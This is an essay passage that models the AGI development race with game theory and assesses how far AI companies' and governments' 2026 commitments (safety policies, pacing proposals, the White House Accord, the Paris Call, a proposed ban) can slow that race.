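Developers can also promise to be more careful without stopping. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI.

They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. They also identify a critical market size below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI, and above which they race even though achieving it has negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms do this because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

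A simplified model, which is not theirs, shows how this happens. Each of n firms spends a share of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, the risk of disaster equals the share of its own resources that it spent on speed. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival 0 and a disaster −1, so enmity (e) is 0.5. A firm that spends y on speed while each rival spends x has an expected payoff of

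(y − 2y² − (n − 1)x²)/(y + (n − 1)x)

In equilibrium no firm gains by changing y, and all of them spend the same. Setting the derivative to zero at y = x gives

x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff of a firm that alone spends nothing on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
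| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

The critical size here is three firms. With five firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would give every firm a payoff of 0. But a firm that drops out alone does even worse than it would by racing, because it gives up its own chance of winning and still faces its rivals' systems.

Suppose that one of two firms binds itself to spending 10 percent on speed, down from 20. Its rival is then more likely to win anyway, so the rival gains less from extra speed, and the safety of its own system matters more often. The rival cuts its spending on speed from 20 to 15.5 percent. The risk of disaster falls from 20 to 13 percent, and both firms' expected payoffs rise, the first firm's from 0.20 to 0.22 and its rival's from 0.20 to 0.38. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise list commitment devices among the policies that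 can improve welfare. UChicago Harris reports their finding that a convincing commitment by one company should slow its competitors and can leave everyone better off.

The promise has to be believable, because the first firm would gain by breaking it. If it secretly went back to spending about 18 percent while its rival stayed at 15.5 percent, its payoff would rise to 0.27. The firm can also promise too much restraint. If it promised to spend only 5 percent, the rival would still spend 12 percent, and the first firm's payoff would fall to 0.18, less than with no promise. Gan also found that one firm's restraint has limits even when rivals respond to it.

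Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine several other policies:

- Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on doom risk changes direction at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because some of them go into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few competitors.
- Consolidation can help by reducing the number of firms. Dziuda suggests combining it with support for those that remain.
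- A cautious public project can offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Its caution is also a promise, which a later government could abandon.

The model could also explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support regulation because common rules ease the pressure to give up safety. Such a rule is a conditional promise that the government enforces.

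Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In this earlier model, all N developers put their systems to use, and the least restricted one determines the risk for everyone. Let v be the value of winning compared with the harm from a catastrophe, and r how strongly a less restricted system improves the chance of winning. If the risk rises steadily as developers loosen their restrictions, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

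1/(1 + N²(1 + v/N)/((N − 1)rv))

provided that this is below the risk from a system with no restrictions. At v = 0.1, which corresponds to an enmity of only 0.09, and r = 3, the risk is 6.7 percent with two developers and 4.5 percent with five. At r = 30, it is 42 and 32 percent.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes harm. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes beyond everyone else's limits adds the same danger to itself however many rivals it has, but its chance of winning improves less when there are more of them. In the simplified model above, a firm's carelessness causes harm only if the firm wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. In both models, a single developer is better than two. Merging five developers into four helps if only the winner's system is dangerous, but may make things worse if every developer's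 system is dangerous.

In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer determines which levels of restriction can last, so a commitment has no effect if it makes only the other developers less eager to win. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a developer that holds back alone loses the contest without reducing the risk. But Polborn notes that if developers choose one after another, only the safest equilibrium remains. A developer that visibly commits before the others can therefore prevent a race that nobody wants.

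### Sharing the prize through a windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues added it to Armstrong and colleagues' race model to test whether it would also make developers more careful.

Let t be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Firms may not value the donations as much as their own profits, so the model includes a "donation enmity", g. This measures how bad a firm thinks it is for the prize to go to good causes, on the same scale as enmity. At g = 0 a donation is as good as winning, and at g = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

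Winning safely is then worth 1 − tg instead of 1. The winner and the loser value the donated part equally, so only the part that the winner keeps separates them, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − t)e. Dividing this by the new value of winning gives the enmity that now drives the race:

(1 − t)e/(1 − tg)

In the paper's standard case, there are two firms, m = 2, e = 0.5, and all capabilities are public. Without a clause, the earlier formula gives a disaster risk of 23 percent. Each firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.77 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.58. The table shows what happens if donation enmity is 0.3.

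| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

The firms do best by pledging everything. They give up profits, but they no longer have a reason to sacrifice safety to win them. At a donation enmity of 0.5, however, a full pledge would be worth only 0.50 to each firm, and both would refuse. The highest donation enmity at which firms would accept a full pledge is 1 minus their payoff without a clause. That limit is 0.42 here. With five firms it rises to 0.67, because the race without a clause is more dangerous. Firms would then accept a full pledge even if they would rather see a rival keep the money than have it go to those causes.

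A full pledge eliminates the risk only if capabilities are public. By the earlier formulas, if each firm knew only its own capability, the pledge would reduce the risk from 19 to about 8 percent, because even firms that hardly care who wins would rather not lose to a less careful rival.

A firm also has to trust that the others will take part. Bova and colleagues solve this with an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. A firm that signs then doesn't risk being the only one to give its prize away, so it has to decide only whether everyone joining is better than nobody joining. However, a single refusal would cancel the clause, so each firm could hold out for better terms.

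Firms that already know who is ahead may still agree to a clause. For example, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 has a safety level of 0.4 without a clause. A pledge of 68 percent is the smallest that lets the leader take every precaution and still win. At a donation enmity of 0.3, this pledge doubles the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.80 and raises the trailing firm's from 0.20 to 0.64.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms which sign early would have no incentive to leave once they learn their positions. Their formulas support this only for close races. After a full pledge, the leader gets 0.70. Without one, a leader ahead by more than 0.35 would get more than that, because its lead already lets it be fairly safe. In the standard case, 68 percent of races have a lead that large. The firm most likely to win is therefore also the most likely to want to leave, so the clause has to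 be hard to leave. Bova and colleagues acknowledge O'Keefe's worry that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

### Comparing commitment devices

Each device changes a different part of the last-resort condition, so the condition provides a way to compare them. For example, suppose a trailing side is sure to lose if it waits, has an enmity of 0.6, and has a system that fails harmlessly half the time. Without any device, it tolerates a disaster risk of up to 30 percent.

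| Device | What it changes | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
| Guarantee that halves the loss from defeat | Enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 15% |
| Merger with the only rival | There is no one left to lose to | 0% |
| Liability that doubles the developer's own loss from a disaster | A disaster costs 2 instead of 1 | 15% |
| Deposit worth 0.1, forfeited on early release | Release costs 0.1 whatever happens | 20% |
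| Verification that shows defeat is only half as likely as feared | The chance of defeat falls to 50% | 15% |

Each figure assumes that the device works completely. For a side that really is losing, several of them don't.

If losing the race would bankrupt a company, liability for a disaster can't make it any worse off. Damage to its reputation won't matter either, since a company that expects to close has no future customers to lose. Kapelko's broker relies on a similar penalty, which is to exclude labs that cheat from later deals. That may keep labs honest in the middle of a race, but not a lab that expects the next release to decide the outcome. Tan's version of liability, in which developers deposit money beforehand, is stronger, but only if a company that waits and loses the race would get its deposit back. If creditors would take the money anyway, the company loses nothing by forfeiting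 it.

Verification helps when the trailing side is too pessimistic, but if its pessimism is justified, accurate information leaves it at least as willing to gamble as before. Even then, verification can show the trailing side that the leader's system is safe, which removes any reason to gamble to prevent a more dangerous release.

Merging two developers completely removes the incentive to release early if they are the only ones racing. Otherwise, the merged company could still lose to a remaining rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profits, as a merged company would. Competition leads to premature deployment when the first mover has an advantage, especially when the firms' technologies are similar. But competing firms may also delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, in which case a merger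 could bring deployment forward.

### What a losing side could accept

A guarantee to the loser directly weakens the reason to gamble on an early release, because it makes losing less bad. For a company, this could be a share of the winner's profits or access to its technology. For a state, it could be a promise that the winner will respect its borders and government. A windfall clause is a weak guarantee of this kind because the money goes to good causes rather than to the loser, so it would offer little comfort to someone who mainly fears bankruptcy or conquest.

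The leader has a selfish reason to offer a guarantee. Suppose the trailing side is about to release a system with a 20 percent risk of disaster, a 50 percent chance of harmless failure and a 30 percent chance of winning. If the leader's enmity is also 0.6, its expected loss from the release is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.38, so it would be better off giving up anything worth less than that to prevent the release.

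But the leader, like Schelling's victim, will gladly promise generosity while the danger lasts and has no reason to keep its word once it has won. The trailing side will take this into account. If the guarantee would halve its loss from defeat, and it thinks the promise will hold with probability b, the risk of disaster it will tolerate is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3b). To prevent a release that carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, the leader has to convince the trailing side that the promise is at least two thirds likely to hold.

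The leader can make its promise more believable by giving its rival part of the guarantee before the race ends. A company could give its rival stock or control of some computing power, although competition law may forbid such ties. A state could leave the other side with weapons that would deter a later attack. If Fearon is right that nuclear powers could survive a rival's AGI, some states already have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the winner's goodwill.

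The guarantee also has to protect the people who decide. A share of the winner's profits protects a company's investors but does little for a chief executive who will be dismissed for losing. A promise of personal safety might matter more than better peace terms for their country to war leaders who fear for their lives, like those in Goemans's study. But voters may object to rewarding people who threaten to endanger everyone, and doing so could encourage others to make the same threat.

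A condition can reduce both problems. Suppose the trailing side keeps its guarantee only if it doesn't release early. If it waits, its loss is 0.3. If it releases and the system fails harmlessly, it loses the guarantee as well as the race, and its loss is 0.6. Release is then better than waiting only when

d < 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6

The right-hand side is 0, so the trailing side would no longer accept any risk of disaster. An unconditional guarantee of the same size would have left the tolerated risk at 15 percent. Even if the trailing side thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the winner will keep its word, making the guarantee conditional reduces the tolerated risk from 22.5 to 15 percent.

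The conditional guarantee works because it once again gives a desperate competitor something to lose, as the confession did for the kidnapper's victim. But the leader has to be able to tell whether the competitor has released a system. The leader would probably notice a public launch, but might not notice if a trailing developer secretly used an unready system to speed up its own research.

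## What have AI companies and governments committed themselves to?

Most promises by AI companies would cost little to break, because the company that makes the promise can also rewrite it.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

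In the last-resort condition, OpenAI's promise works like a merger with the leader, which removes the trailing side's reason to gamble. The promise also applies at the right moment, when OpenAI is losing. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and a losing company has an incentive to find fault with the winner. The charter provides for no outside judge or penalty. The promise also doesn't apply if the leader is careless, which is when a safety-minded developer is most tempted to preempt.

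### Safety policies with exceptions for competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. All three have included exceptions that apply if rivals are less careful.

| Policy | What allows the company to do less | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and justify the decision publicly |
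| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Left open |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm and announce the change, add no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |

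In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to pause training whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. It dropped that promise in version 3 of the policy, from February 2026. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

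A promise that asks only the leader to wait binds nobody in a close race, because every company can truthfully say that it is not clearly ahead. It also does not restrain a company that has fallen behind, which is when companies take last-resort gambles. There is some logic in exempting trailing companies, since a pause by one of them may do little to reduce the danger.

Anthropic justified its 2024 exception by arguing that if a rival was already endangering the world, Anthropic's own system would add little risk. This argument is most plausible for misuse. If anyone can download a model that helps people make a biological weapon, another company achieves less by blocking the same help in its own product. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each system can escape separately, so each one adds risk.

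Such exceptions can also trigger one another. If one reckless company leads a second to relax its safeguards, the second company's decision may meet the condition for relaxing safeguards in a third company's policy. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer slows this process, but OpenAI's standard still depends on that developer's.

A conditional promise deters a rival only if the rival cares how others would respond. A company that already ignores the danger probably won't hold back to preserve its competitors' safeguards.

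These policies have some legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so openly weakening a framework is less likely to bring a penalty than secretly breaking it.

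At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The agreement makes no exception for what rivals do, but it lets the companies set the thresholds themselves and has no penalties for breaking it.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed by late September, and that they asked for US support of an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The statement doesn't bind any company, but it may help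 in a stag hunt because it shows each company that many people working for its rivals want to be able to slow down.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. He summarises its three steps in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- Companies should admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts with the same kind of access as employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry should jointly govern the pace of AI.
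- The United States should seek safety agreements with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone, and Amodei reports that evaluators have started work. This is a useful start because evaluators inside a company could notice a secret acceleration early, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But they would have to be free to tell the other companies, or a regulator, what they found.

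The second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei also announced several steps that Anthropic is taking without waiting for rivals. The company has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said this was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, as quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

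The most unusual step is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has said the wait could grow over time. Its effect depends on how fast AI is improving itself. Suppose that each model helps to build the next and that this work stops during the wait. If a new generation takes 90 days, the wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, which slows progress to 87 percent of its former speed. If a generation takes only a week, the cycle triples to 21 days. Anthropic could go through at most 26 generations a year, however fast the models become. The rule therefore slows progress only slightly now and would matter most during the very rapid progress it is meant to prevent. The actual slowdown would be smaller than these figures, because staff could keep using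 the previous model during the wait.

Unlike Anthropic's February policy, these steps don't depend on what rivals do. They are also easy to reverse. Amodei calls them first steps that he hopes to formalise, and a competitor can't see when Anthropic starts a training run or which model its researchers are using.

Amodei believes that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice. This probably works for practices that are easy to adopt and attractive to recruits. Anthropic's pause commitment was a harder test, because keeping it could have made the company fall behind, and Anthropic gave it up when rivals pressed ahead.

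Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can't check that promise, because it depends on what the company believes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs. A company this confident may never conclude that AI can't be built safely.

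### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

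Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is right about the current proposal, since it sets no limit for a company to exceed, but the criticism is too harsh on the idea itself. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean a limit that rises with safety, and in their model it can remove the danger entirely.

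OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next token, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8 and its loss is 2.08. Improving to one in seven lowers the perplexity to 7 and the loss to 1.95. Because better prediction lowers perplexity, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

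OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Under his plan, each company would promise not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a particular milestone. He also published OpenAI's scores. Pachocki admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

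Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. This is a small example of rivals responding to each other's openness. That openness could also hurt them if public knowledge of capabilities makes a close race more dangerous.

Kaplan finds loss useful for research but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Companies measure loss after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, and might also move some of its ordinary training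 to that stage, which the limit would not cover.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of this gap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the result applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over directly, and the slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would put more money into methods the limit didn't restrict.

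The proposal ties raising the limit to how well people can monitor a model, but it gives no numerical measure of this. Perplexity measures only capability. Without an agreed test of monitoring, each company would judge its own safeguards, as it does under its present policy.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Gan describes its four layers of oversight:

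1. Internal controls monitor a model's alignment and its capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though according to its text, it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

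The government has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before there are common standards to audit against. The deadlines still make the promise easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor.

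Gan's main criticism is that the accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the speed of development, so a company still gains as much from speeding up. In his model, better safety work can even encourage companies to speed up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept their old pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies would respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would not reduce the incentive to speed up.

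The model doesn't cover everything an audit might do. An auditor could find a fault the company had missed, and a board committee might then delay a release. Gan acknowledges he has not measured how well such oversight works. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a rival would not get proof of restraint.

The accord doesn't limit how fast companies can move, so a company loses little by complying, even if a rival presses ahead. This makes the accord more likely to last than a promise to pause, but less useful for slowing a race. It also leaves out Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, all of which received an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index.

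### The Paris Call and the proposed ban

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Alerts about an accident at one company could still help the others avoid the same mistake.

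The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If it became law, it would bind every American developer regardless of what rivals did. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover existing systems.

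Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. This overlaps with Amodei's proposed speed limit, but Amodei wants to slow such development and keep it under human oversight, not forbid it. A narrow rule would be easier to define than a ban on superintelligence, but harder to enforce. An inspector can more easily see that a company has released a powerful model than determine how much of the work an AI did in building it.

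### Objections to agreed limits

Critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The effect depends on the rule. If every developer had to pay $10 million for an audit, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half of it, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.05%. A limit on the strongest models has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders and lets developers below the limit catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces eventually loses its lead.

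The objection is stronger when established companies write the rules. That may happen under the accord, whose signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman acknowledge that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

Competition law is a second difficulty because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Gan notes that even the meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. He responds that US law can treat joint research and safety standards more leniently than agreements on prices or output, with courts weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. He doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless, since companies could use safety talks to coordinate on other things.

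Pachocki's version reduces the legal risk, because each company would adopt the limit individually. But this also weakens the commitment, since a company that has made no agreement with its rivals owes them nothing if it changes its mind. A law would solve both problems, because companies that obey a common legal limit don't need a private agreement. This is a good reason for Amodei to take his proposal to Congress, even if Anthropic might also gain an advantage from it.

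The most serious objection to an American limit is that it would not bind developers abroad and could let a trailing competitor take the lead. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier.

This matters more the longer the delay. In Gan's example of two countries, the leader could stop for 12 months before its rival caught up, so a six-week delay would use up only a small part of its lead. A slowdown of several years, like the one under the common rule in Gan's model of three labs, would need foreign developers to slow down too.

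Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder. No such body exists. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. A hotline could help either government correct a mistaken fear about the other, but it wouldn't oblige either of them to wait.
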